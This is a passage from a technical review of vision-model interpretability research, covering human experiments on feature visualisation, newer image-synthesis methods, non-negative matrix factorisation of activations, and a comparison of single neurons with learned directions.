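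The team recruited 323 crowd workers and analysed the answers of 50 in each of five conditions. Accuracy was 67% with synthetic references, and between 66% and 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred except for the most important patch. Without any references it was 60%, while random guessing would give 50%.

The synthetic images improved accuracy by about 7 points, and real photographs did just as well. Some of this accuracy is achievable without reference images. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible scored 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose square covers the area with less contrast. These rules work because networks tend to respond to conspicuous things that people also notice.

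Carelessness among participants doesn't seem to explain the results. Two of the researchers took the test themselves in every condition and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers. The blurred photographs nearly revealed the answer by showing which patch mattered in each image, but they helped no more than the other references. I think this means some trials were simply hard.

A square of fixed size can't neatly cover an irregular feature. The two squares also had much more similar effects in some trials than in others, and accuracy tended to be higher when their effects differed more.

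The experiment is therefore better evidence that synthetic images have no special advantage over real examples than that pictures are nearly useless. But that supposed advantage was the main reason to prefer optimisation to real examples.

Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how often participants agreed with each other, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average never exceeded 0.40, and people who saw synthetic images were relatively inconsistent. Two people who look at the same dictionary entry may well form different ideas of what the channel does.

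### Larger and newer networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-image choice on nine networks to test whether networks newer than GoogLeNet are easier to interpret. There was reason to hope so. A network with more units has less need to pack several features into each one, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like those of humans, so they might rely on more human-like features. The smallest network tested was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers tested 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

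Scale made no practical difference to how well people predicted a neuron's responses. With photographs as references, people were about 80% accurate for every network. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were somewhat harder. The networks differed far more in how accurately they classified images, from about 60% to 85%.

With synthetic references, accuracy fell as the networks got better at classification, perhaps partly because researchers had developed the synthesis method mainly on GoogLeNet. To make the comparison fairer, the 2023 team chose the settings separately for each unit. They left vision transformers out of this condition because there was no accepted method for them. Photographs helped more than synthetic images in every network where the team compared the two, even a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist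 small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. However, that version's synthetic images were clearly more helpful than those of the ordinary ResNet-50.

All these scores come from the easiest version of the task, which uses photographs from the extreme ends of each unit's activation range. For two of the networks, the team also tried less extreme photographs. When the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply with real references and almost to chance with synthetic ones. With real references, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units that were clearest in the easy version weren't reliably the clearest in the harder ones.

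This is a serious problem for a semantic dictionary, because the viewer mostly needs to know about activations more moderate than the extremes shown in its pictures. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million photographs, so nearly 13,000 lie above the 99th percentile for any unit. When someone looks up a position in an ordinary photograph, the dictionary lists the channels with the highest activations there, but few of those channels will be near their own maximum.

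For nearly all the networks, people who saw photographs were more often right when they felt sure, but among people who saw synthetic images, this was true for at most two networks.

### Scoring above chance by elimination

Even the 80% figure overstates what people learn about a unit, because participants can use the weakly activating references to choose correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. If those references all show corn and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, the other is probably correct.

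Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues measured this effect on two of the nine networks in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026). They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's activation range, which carry little information about the unit. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. In 2023, ResNet-50 had seemed slightly easier to interpret, with a score of 83% compared with 80% for ViT-B/32. Measured from these baselines, the order reverses, because ViT-B/32's score is more than 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50's is 23 points above.

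Colin and colleagues therefore developed two tasks that people cannot solve by ruling out a wrong photograph. Before either task, participants study a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activate a feature, and heat maps showing where the feature was active in each. In the first task, they click on the part of a new photograph where they expect the feature to be active. Clicks are scored against a heat map of the feature, with 50 for a point of average activation. In the second, participants describe the feature in their own words, and software measures how similar different people's descriptions are.

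The team used sparse autoencoders to find the features, which are learned directions rather than single neurons. They tested six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Two of the networks learned from class labels. The other four are foundation models, which developers train for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text.

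| Network | Training | Where the feature is active | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

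All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the network of the same size trained with labels. People were most confident about DINOv2, even though it scored lowest on both location and agreement.

The best predictor of a network's scores was how concentrated its features were. People did better when a feature was active in one small region, such as an ear, than when it was spread over much of the photograph. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, which may be why it scored higher than DINOv2.

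Colin and colleagues conclude that how capable a network is has little to do with how interpretable it is. Their evidence is fairly weak, since with six networks only a very strong correlation would be statistically significant. The correlations between classification accuracy and interpretability scores were negative, between −0.48 and −0.60, so there could still be a trade-off. The results do count against the hope that better networks will become easier to interpret without anyone aiming for it.

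### What the extremes leave open

The experiments so far test what people can learn from a visualisation. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that a visualisation doesn't have to reflect how a unit processes natural images at all.

Part of their evidence is that synthesised and real cats produced similar activations in GoogLeNet only in the last third of the network. The network can therefore process a synthesised cat differently from a real one and still produce the "cat" output, and the fur and ears seen in the synthesised picture may not be what it uses to recognise cats in photographs.

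Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, because a picture can show the right parts of a cat with unusual colours and edges. But the difference continued into the middle layers, which supposedly respond to textures and parts of objects. The comparison is limited because it used pictures of output units, whose meaning is known, while a semantic dictionary uses pictures of hidden units. Similarity is also only a minimum requirement, because a synthesised image that activated the same units as a photograph could still be misleading in other ways.

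Their theorem about a unit's extremes also bounds the prediction error. If the highest and lowest activations are 10 and 0, predicting 5 for every new input is never wrong by more than 5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other way of using the extremes can guarantee a smaller error, because for any method there is a possible unit with the same extremes for which the method is wrong by at least 5 on some input.

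Knowing that the unit's function is convex (its graph never bends downwards) doesn't help. A strict, known limit on how quickly the activation can change helps a little, because it can guarantee that people can tell whether a new input's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest. Exact prediction is guaranteed only in trivial cases, such as a function that is constant or a straight line with a single number as its input.

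The theorem is compatible with people scoring 92% in the two-image choice, because it covers the worst case over all possible units and inputs, while the experiments measured average performance on real networks and photographs. If pictures work, it is because trained networks happen to be more regular than the theorem's worst case. Only experiments can show how much more regular they are, and the sharp drop at the 99th percentile suggests the difference is small. Someone who controls the network can also deliberately make its visualisations misleading, and real examples can be manipulated too.

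### Better synthetic images

A defender of feature visualisation could reply that most of these experiments tested a technique from 2017. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced a newer one, MACO. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). MACO keeps the magnitudes at values typical of natural images and optimises only the phases, which prevents much of the unnatural noise.

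Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, changed the goal itself. Their method doesn't try to activate the unit as strongly as possible. For a hidden channel, it works as follows:

1. Cut photographs into patches and keep the 50 that activate the channel most, each from a different photograph.
2. Record how the activations in several earlier layers are distributed over these patches.
3. Weight the activations by an estimate of how much each one contributed to the channel, so that the grass around a bird counts for little if the channel responds to beaks.
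4. Optimise a new image until its weighted activations have the same distribution.

Older methods often fill the image with copies of the same eye or snout, since each copy raises the activation. VITAL discourages this because real photographs rarely contain so many eyes or snouts.

The team tested the pictures on 58 volunteers, using three tasks. First, people rated from 1 to 5 how well a picture matched the name of a class. Second, they rated how well a picture of a hidden unit matched the real patches that activated it most. Third, they described a picture in their own words, and software compared the description with the name of the class.

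VITAL did much better than MACO on all three tasks. In the two rating tasks, it received roughly ten times as many scores of 4 or 5. In the description task, the descriptions' median similarity to the correct name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL. Even at the 5th percentile, similarity was about 0.5 for VITAL, compared with about 0.25 for the other methods.

These margins are large, but the tasks favour VITAL to some extent. In the second task, pictures do better if they resemble the unit's top patches, and VITAL builds its pictures from patches chosen in much the same way. The other two tasks used output units, whose meaning is already known. For a hamburger unit, VITAL starts from photographs of hamburgers, so producing a recognisable hamburger is less of an achievement.

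A second study, with 42 people, is more informative because its answers could be marked right or wrong. It followed the 2021 protocol and used a ResNet-50. For nine hidden units, people answered correctly 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the 2017 method. These percentages match 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126, which would be three answers per person for each method, so VITAL led MACO by about eight answers. The 2017 method scored 67% in the original 2021 experiment, which suggests that these trials were considerably easier.

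Neither study reports a condition with real photographs as the references, so they don't show whether VITAL has closed the gap that Borowski and colleagues found. The method also gives up some of what made synthetic images attractive. Its pictures are in effect a blend of real examples, so they depend on which collection of photographs it searches. They also take two to three minutes per hidden unit to produce, so a layer with 528 channels would take about a day.

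### From one channel to a whole interface

Barez and colleagues define an explanation's utility as the probability that people predict a model correctly with it, minus the probability without it. The utility of synthetic images depended on what people were asked to predict. It was about 32 percentage points in the first two-image experiment and 7 when people had to predict the effect of hiding part of a photograph.

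Someone using a semantic dictionary has different questions from the participants in these experiments. The interface already shows how strongly each channel fired, so the user wants to know which part of the photograph made it fire and whether that mattered for the network's answer. The task of clicking where a feature is active comes closest to the first question, and no experiment asked participants to judge the second. Of the 2018 article's three conditions for trust, the experiments mainly address whether the pictures show a unit's meaning accurately.

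A dictionary also shows several entries at once, which could make the viewer's job harder or easier. The entries are related. If they were independent, people who recognise a feature from a single synthetic picture 28% of the time would recognise all four entries at a position less than 1% of the time. But a viewer who sees a floppy ear and short fur will find it easier to recognise a snout, and can check all three against the photograph. The experiments hid this context to measure each unit separately, so they may underestimate how well people read the interface.

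When channels interact, someone could predict each one perfectly and still misunderstand the layer or be wrong about the network's answer. Barez and colleagues have a separate measure of practical use, which is the probability that people fix a model's error with an explanation minus the probability that they fix it without one. To apply this measure to a semantic dictionary, researchers could give two groups the same misclassified photographs, let only one group use the dictionary, and compare how many errors each group fixes.

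## Grouping neurons to reduce what the viewer must read

A single layer of GoogLeNet, mixed4d, has 528 channels, which is more than most people will read. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that an interface has to be "human-scale" as well as meaningful. This should be possible because many channels and positions fire together consistently enough to count as one unit, while others barely fire and can be left out of an overview. The article finds these groups with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and gives each group its own picture.

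### Factorising one photograph

The software first flattens the activation cube into a matrix A, with one row per position and one column per channel. For mixed4d, that makes 196 rows and 528 columns. NMF then looks for two smaller matrices, W and H, whose product is as close as possible to A:

minimise ‖A − WH‖² subject to W ≥ 0 and H ≥ 0

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and the two conditions rule out negative entries. The designer chooses the number of groups. Each group has one column in W, which gives the group's strength at every position, so the interface can draw the column as a heat map over the photograph. Each group also has one row in H, which gives how much of each channel the group contains. With six groups, W and H together hold 4,344 numbers, but the viewer sees only six pictures and six heat maps.

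Here is an invented example with four positions from a photograph of the puppy on a lawn, and three channels.

| Position | Floppy ear | Short fur | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Top of head | 4.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Lawn | 0.3 | 1.4 | 6.2 |
| Edge of ear, against lawn | 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

With two groups, NMF can find the recipes (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), where the numbers are the amounts of floppy ear, short fur and grass. A viewer would probably call the first group "dog" and the second "grass". The short-fur channel is in both groups because in this example it also fires a little on blades of grass.

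| Position | Strength of "dog" | Strength of "grass" | Rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 3 | 0 | 6, 3, 0 |
| Top of head | 2 | 0 | 4, 2, 0 |
| Lawn | 0 | 2 | 0, 2, 6 |
| Edge of ear, against lawn | 1 | 1 | 2, 2, 3 |

The squared differences between the rebuilt and original activations add up to 2.94, which is 2.4% of the sum of the squared original activations (124.94). No other pair of groups would give a smaller error. Two thirds of the error comes from the edge of the ear, where the short fur neuron fires at 3.2 but the groups reproduce only 2.0.

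A group's recipe is a direction in the same space as an activation vector, so feature visualisation can turn it into a picture, just as it does for each position in an activation grid. The picture for "dog" would combine floppy ear and short fur, with floppy ear weighted twice as heavily.

### Why the groups tend to be readable

The directions (2, 2, 3) and (2, 0, −3), which are the sum and difference of the two recipes, also rebuild the table exactly. The lawn is then the first direction minus the second, which a viewer would have to read as "dog and grass together, minus dog without grass". NMF can't produce this description because it allows neither the negative entry nor the subtraction. Its groups can only add to each other, so each one has to stand for something that is there. This restriction suits GoogLeNet, whose activations are never negative.

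Principal component analysis (PCA) has no such condition. With the same number of directions, it rebuilds the activations at least as accurately as NMF, but the directions often cancel each other out. The 2018 team said only that, in their experience, groups from NMF seemed more independent and more meaningful.

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of this on 157 people. Participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted and five rows of example images, each illustrating a different direction. They chose the row that matched the highlighted region, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The directions came from NMF, PCA or k-means clustering, which assigns each activation vector to a single cluster.

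| Network and photographs | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three conditions, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. Each score comes from only about 17 people. The highlighted regions also came from photographs that activated the direction strongly, which makes the task easier. On ImageNet, people who saw PCA's directions were about as confident as people who saw NMF's, but were wrong much more often.

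*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that clustering, PCA, NMF and sparse autoencoders all solve the same factorisation problem under different constraints. On ResNet-50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for clustering. When the directions were computed from different subsets of the photographs, they changed most with PCA (a score of 0.38), less with NMF (0.14) and least with clustering (0.08). NMF is therefore almost as accurate as PCA and much more stable, which matters if people are going to learn what the groups mean.

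### Activations, gradients or attributions

Factorising a layer's activations produces groups that summarise what the layer detected. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* points out that the same method can be applied to gradients, to describe what would change the output, or to attributions, to describe what produced it.

Grouping by attributions instead of activations can change which groups appear. At the puppy's ear in the earlier example, the short-fur neuron fired strongly but added almost nothing to the Labrador score, so it would be prominent in groups made from activations and nearly absent from groups made from attributions. Gradients and attributions can be negative, so NMF can't be applied to them directly.

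The team also tried to make groups in neighbouring layers fit together, so that a group for "ear" and a group for "snout" in one layer feed a group for "dog head" in the next. To do this, the software splits each activation according to how much it contributes to each of the later groups, then factorises the result. The team weren't confident that this was the best method.

### Using the same groups for many inputs

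The 2018 groups are specific to one photograph, and the article warns against reusing them on another. Suppose a second photograph has a short-haired cat on a sofa, and at one position only the short-fur channel fires, at 5.0. The closest approximation using the example's "dog" and "grass" groups gives 1.8 for floppy ear, 1.3 for short fur and 1.2 for grass. This loses 73% of the squared activation and shows an ear and grass that aren't there.

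Making new groups for every photograph avoids this error, but then the viewer can't build up a vocabulary, because group 1 in one photograph is unrelated to group 1 in the next. Each group also needs a new picture, whereas a channel keeps the same picture across photographs.

Later methods factorise many images together. Zhang and colleagues find a single set of recipes for all the training images of one class, such as a breed of dog. For a new image of that class, they keep the recipes fixed and solve only for the strengths.

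Sharing recipes across images doesn't guarantee that a group marks the same thing in each one. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, give an example in which the leading group for "electric guitar" marks a different region in each photograph. Their method chooses the names first. A language model proposes 25 short phrases for the class, such as "maple neck" and "tuning pegs". CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text, estimates where each phrase applies in the training images. The method uses these maps as W and solves only for H, so each phrase names a group. In their examples, "maple neck" marks the neck of the guitar each time.

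The drawback is that the groups can only cover what the language model proposes, and it would be unlikely to propose the 2018 article's column of shimmering light on water.

### Naming and testing groups in a game-playing agent

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applied NMF to a network that plays CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent has to avoid enemies and buzzsaws and collect a coin at the end of each level. At every step, the network receives a 64 by 64 pixel image of the game and outputs its next move and a value, which is roughly its estimate of the chance of reaching the coin.

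The team sampled a few thousand frames and used Integrated Gradients to calculate how much each neuron in one layer contributed to the value. To avoid negative entries in the matrix, they separated the positive and negative attributions and stacked them as extra rows. They then factorised the matrix and named the resulting groups by hand.

Feature visualisation produced only clouds of colour on this network, so each group's entry shows patches from real frames instead. Most groups had simple names, such as "coin" or "enemy moving left". A few groups from a separate factorisation of the activations were harder to name, including one the team labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". The coin group also responded to a white square in the corner of the screen that indicates the agent's speed. A viewer would miss this if the group's entry showed only coins.

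The interface overlays the groups on the game in different colours, which helped the team explain some of the agent's errors. In one frame, the value rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

To test their reading of the groups, Hilton and colleagues edited the network. If v is a group's recipe, the matrix

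P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes the part of any activation vector that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. They built P into the next layer's weights, so that layer could no longer receive the group's signal. If the "buzzsaw" group really detects buzzsaws, the edited agent should run into more buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. Each version played 10,000 levels, and the table gives the percentage that it failed for each reason.

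| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| "Buzzsaw" group removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| "Enemy moving left" group removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

These effects are large and mostly specific, though failures caused by enemies moving right also rose eightfold after the second edit, possibly because enemies can turn round. These results are much stronger evidence for a label than a person's impression of the examples, because the label predicted what would happen when the team changed the network.

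The edited agent could still detect buzzsaws, though. It failed 12.76% of levels because of them, whereas the original agent failed 32.2% when the team made the buzzsaws invisible. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, so a viewer would be wrong to assume that the group includes them all, even though the label correctly describes what the group does.

Each recipe also consisted almost entirely of one channel, so removing a group was close to switching off a channel. The experiment supports using NMF to find the important channels in a layer of 32, but it gives less evidence about groups that combine many channels.

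How readable the groups were depended on how many levels the network was trained on. Two researchers judged whether the groups made sense and, on average, accepted 20% of them after training on 100 levels and 84% after training on 100,000. They disagreed about one network trained on 100 levels, where one researcher accepted 52.5% of the groups and the other 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues call the results illustrative, partly because the researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had seen.

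### How far people agree on names

Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues studied this disagreement in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) by asking five people to group and name activations from a classifier of bird species. Instead of NMF, they used a small extra network that compressed 4,096 features into five for each of 12 species and reproduced the classifier's decisions almost exactly. For each photograph, they kept only the features that supplied 90% of the evidence for the species, usually two or three, and drew a heat map for each feature.

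The annotators saw all the heat maps for a species together, without knowing which feature each came from. They could sort the maps into any groups they liked, name the groups, and leave out maps that made no sense to them.

For most species, the five annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the heat maps unnamed. They largely agreed on which ones, since most heat maps got a name from either all five people or none. Some of the unnamed heat maps highlighted the edge of the photograph or an unclear patch of background. Most photographs had at least one named heat map, but for most annotators, fewer than half of the photographs had names for all their heat maps.

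The team compared the annotators in pairs:

| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Heat maps named by both people, as a share of those named by either | 0.79 |
| Of those named by both, share in matching groups (one group to one group) | 0.78 |
| The same, if one person's group can match several of the other's | 0.91 |
| Share of one-to-one matches with equivalent names | 0.57 |
| Share of one-to-one matches where one name at least covers part of the other | 0.98 |

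Multiplying the first two figures suggests that about 62% of the heat maps named by either person ended up in matching groups. Including the 0.57 for equivalent names lowers this to about 35%. So people mostly saw the same patterns, but they often grouped them differently and chose different words. One person might use "wing" where another used "open wing" and "body". The 0.98 for compatible names is less impressive than it looks because "wing" counts as compatible with "wing and eye".

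The scores don't correct for chance agreement, which could be high for some species. With one annotator's names, for example, "eye" alone explained 88% of the black-capped vireo photographs. That summary is still useful because an expert could judge whether the eye is enough to identify the species.

The five features often had no single meaning. Annotators gave a feature its most common name in only 48% to 58% of the heat maps they named for it, depending on the annotator. One permanent label per feature would therefore often not match what a person saw in the heat map. Some mismatches would be minor, such as "eye" instead of "head", but compressing thousands of features into five probably also combined unrelated things.

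### What a short list leaves out

Using fewer groups leaves the viewer less to read but loses more information, and the reconstruction error only partly shows how much that loss matters. The two groups in the example lost only 2.4% of the squared activation, but that loss could still change the network's answer if later layers relied on short fur at the edge of the ear.

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, found this problem in real networks. They took photographs that ResNet-34 classified correctly, replaced the activations in a late layer with versions rebuilt from 25 groups, and ran the remaining layers. With groups from CRAFT, another method based on NMF, accuracy on photographs of trains fell from 100% to 40%. Of the three methods tested on ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues' method rebuilt the activations most accurately but changed the network's output probabilities the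 most.

FACE adds a penalty to the factorisation for changing these probabilities:

minimise ½‖A − WH‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

Here p and q are the network's output probabilities with the original and rebuilt activations, KL measures how much they differ, and λ is the weight of the penalty. This method often rebuilds the activations less accurately than the others do, but the network's predictions stay closer to the originals.

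Bhusal and colleagues also tried between 5 and 50 groups per class. They deleted the groups in order of importance and measured how quickly accuracy fell. A fast drop is expected if the groups contain what the network uses. Scores on ImageNet rose sharply up to about 25 groups and then levelled off. On a similar test, Akash and colleagues' named groups scored 0.86 with 10 groups, 0.90 with 25 and 0.95 with 50, where 1 is the best possible score. FACE scored 0.94 with 25 groups, so requiring names seems to have lowered the score slightly. A viewer can manage 25 entries for one class, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

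A hierarchy of groups would let viewers choose how much detail to see. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) built one for language models, whose activations can be negative. It used semi-non-negative factorisation, which requires only the groups' strengths to be non-negative. Neurons can therefore cancel each other within a group, but groups can only add together. It then factorised the groups themselves into fewer, broader groups. In GPT-2, groups for individual days merged into groups such as "weekend", and then into "day of the week".

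To test these groups, Shafran and colleagues amplified the neurons shared by all seven days, which made every day's name more likely as the next word. Amplifying the neurons found only in Thursday's group raised the probability of "Thursday" by far the most and lowered that of most other days. An interface could therefore start with "day of the week" and let the viewer open it to see the seven days. The researchers tested fewer than 500 groups, and it isn't clear how well the method would work with thousands.

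Even a well-chosen number of groups can miss rare cases, because NMF gives every input equal weight, so an unusual one barely affects the result. In the CoinRun network, a substantial part of the attribution in unusual frames often lay outside all the groups. Hilton and colleagues' interface shows this remainder as an extra entry, "residual". The residual has no meaning of its own, but it lets the viewer see when the named groups don't account for what the network is doing.

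## An experiment comparing single neurons with learned directions

Factorising a layer shortens the list of entries and makes each entry stand for a mixture of neurons instead of a single one. If superposition is common, the mixtures should be easier to read, because each can isolate one of the things a polysemantic neuron responds to. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people find them easier. The main earlier comparison, on a language model, relied on a single rater. The March 2026 revision of their paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, reports three online experiments with 481 recruits. Two used ResNet50 and the third used VGG16, an image classifier from 2014.

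### How CRAFT finds directions

The directions came from a method that Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) introduced in *CRAFT*. It applies non-negative matrix factorisation to pieces of photographs:

1. Collect a set of photographs, usually all those that the network assigns to one class.
2. Cut them into crops and enlarge each crop to the network's normal input size.
3. Run the crops through the network up to the chosen layer, and average each channel over all positions, so that each crop gives one activation vector.
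4. Factorise these vectors. Each recipe is a direction, and the crops with the most of it serve as its entry.

A crop contains fewer things than a whole photograph, so a direction is more likely to stand for one of them. If a direction still looks confusing, CRAFT can split it by taking the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorising their activations in an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues tested this by asking volunteers to spot the odd one out among five crops. Splitting raised accuracy from 61% to 67% for people with no background in the field. Experts' accuracy rose from 70% to 75%, but that increase wasn't statistically significant.

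CRAFT also ranks directions by their effect on the output. It multiplies their strengths by random numbers between 0 and 1, runs the remaining layers, and calculates

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except i)] / Var(Y)

where Y is the output. This is the share of the output's variation that would remain, on average, if only direction i's multiplier could change. Unlike activation times gradient, it counts interactions, so an ear and a snout that raise the Labrador score only when they appear together both get a high score.

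In a separate test, people studied a classifier's decisions, then predicted its decisions on new photographs. CRAFT's explanations raised their average accuracy from 62% to 94% for huskies and wolves, and from 75% to 86% for fossil leaves. For two species of fox, accuracy was 52% with CRAFT and 60% without, and none of the other methods tested helped much either. Readable directions can therefore help people predict a network's answers, but not on every problem.

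### Matching each neuron with a direction

Colin and colleagues chose 80 neurons (strictly, channels) from each network, spread over 43 layers of ResNet50 and 11 of VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and used CRAFT to learn ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those photographs. They then kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten.

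Suppose 140 of a neuron's 300 photographs show cat faces, 90 show fox faces and 70 show cars, and CRAFT finds a direction for each. The cat-face direction is strongest in 140 photographs, so it becomes the neuron's partner. CRAFT's other seven directions capture the remaining noise.

The team considered two other rules. A random choice could have picked one of the noisy directions. Choosing the direction that mattered most to the network's predictions would have unfairly favoured directions, since the team hadn't chosen the neurons that way. The rule they chose still gives directions some advantage. The neuron's entry has to cover cats, foxes and cars, while the entry for the direction paired with it covers only cats. A dictionary that replaced this neuron would need all three directions, but the experiment tests only the most common one.

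Participants did the two-image choice with nine reference photographs on each side. One group saw only neurons and the other only directions. Each person did 40 trials, each about a different neuron or direction. The team drew the strongly activating references from the top 150 photographs and the weakly activating ones from the bottom 20. After checks on practice trials, attention and completion time, the team analysed the answers of 133, 130 and 129 people in the three experiments.

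### Sorting photographs by category

The first experiment used much the same task as earlier researchers had, so participants could still choose correctly by elimination. In one trial, they could reject the monkey even though it was hard to say what the strongly activating photographs had in common.

Participants could also match the category without noticing the pattern. For example, someone who sees fish on one side and dogs on the other can choose correctly without realising that the neuron detects fish scales. Colin and colleagues call this a semantic confound.

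For the second and third experiments, the researchers tried to show the same kinds of object on both sides. Software read the ImageNet labels of the strongly activating references and looked for nine photographs with matching labels among the 400 that activated the neuron or direction least. If there weren't enough, it moved up to a broader category in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, and searched again. Within four rounds, it found enough photographs for all but one unit, which the researchers dropped from both conditions.

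After looking through the trials, they concluded that the control was only partly successful. The fish example suggests why. If a neuron fires for nearly every fish, there may be no fish among its 400 weakest photographs, and the software has to use a broader category such as "animal". Participants can then still tell fish from other animals.

### Accuracy for neurons and directions

| Network and task | Directions | Neurons | Difference |
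|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 83.5% | 78.8% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet50, with matched categories | 85.1% | 76.2% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16, with matched categories | 81.5% | 77.1% | 4.4 points |

People did better with learned directions than with single neurons in all three experiments, and each difference was statistically significant. The margin of error on each score was about 1.5 points.

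Matching the categories lowered the score for neurons by 2.6 points, as expected if some people had been sorting by category. The score for directions should have fallen or stayed the same, but it rose by 1.6 points. Different people took part in the two experiments, and a rise that small could easily be due to chance.

In the second experiment, directions cut wrong answers by 37%. If we assume that people either recognised the pattern or guessed, they recognised it in 70% of trials with directions and 52% with neurons. In the other two experiments, directions cut wrong answers by about a fifth. This is a useful improvement, but neurons were often readable too.

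These calculations use a baseline of 50%, but *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a later paper by Colin and colleagues, measured a baseline of 60% for ResNet50's neurons. Nobody has measured the baseline for directions. If a direction's weakly activating photographs resemble each other more than a neuron's do, people can eliminate wrong answers more easily, and part of the difference in the table would not come from understanding the direction.

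### Depth and importance

Directions were easier to recognise in deeper layers, where networks represent objects and their parts. For directions, the correlation between accuracy and depth was 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons, it was 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of directions grows with depth.

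The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, because one correlation can be significant and another not, even if the two don't reliably differ. A standard test of the difference, which treats the units as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.09 for ResNet50 and 0.34 for VGG16. A more direct test would check whether the gap within each matched pair widens with depth.

A direction could also be easy to read yet have no influence on the network's answers. To check for this, the team estimated the importance of each neuron and direction with activation times gradient, using the 300 photographs that activated it most. Directions and neurons did not differ significantly in ResNet50, and directions were slightly more important in VGG16. So the directions weren't readable merely because they described something the network ignores. However, estimating importance from gradients gives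 weaker evidence than removing a direction and seeing what the network gets wrong, as Hilton and colleagues did with the buzzsaw group in CoinRun.

### Which network looks more interpretable

The choice between neurons and directions also changed the comparison of the two networks. They were about equal when judged by neurons, with VGG16 at 77.1% and ResNet50 at 76.2%, but ResNet50 led 85.1% to 81.5% when they were judged by directions. VGG16 had led 89.3% to 87.4% in an earlier automated version of the two-image task, which used neurons.

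Colin and colleagues explain this by how far each direction is spread over the neurons. For a direction d in a layer of p neurons, they calculate

H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the entries' sizes and ‖d‖₂ is the direction's length. In a layer of four neurons, the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1 because it is a single neuron. The direction (3, 4, 0, 0) scores 0.6, and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. ResNet50's directions mix more neurons, so looking at its neurons one at a time hides more of what it has learned.

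The March 2026 revision takes the lower score as a sign that ResNet50 has more superposition. In the published paper's abstract, Colin and colleagues are more cautious, calling ResNet50's representations only "potentially more superposed". The caution is justified because a network can spread its features over several neurons without superposition.

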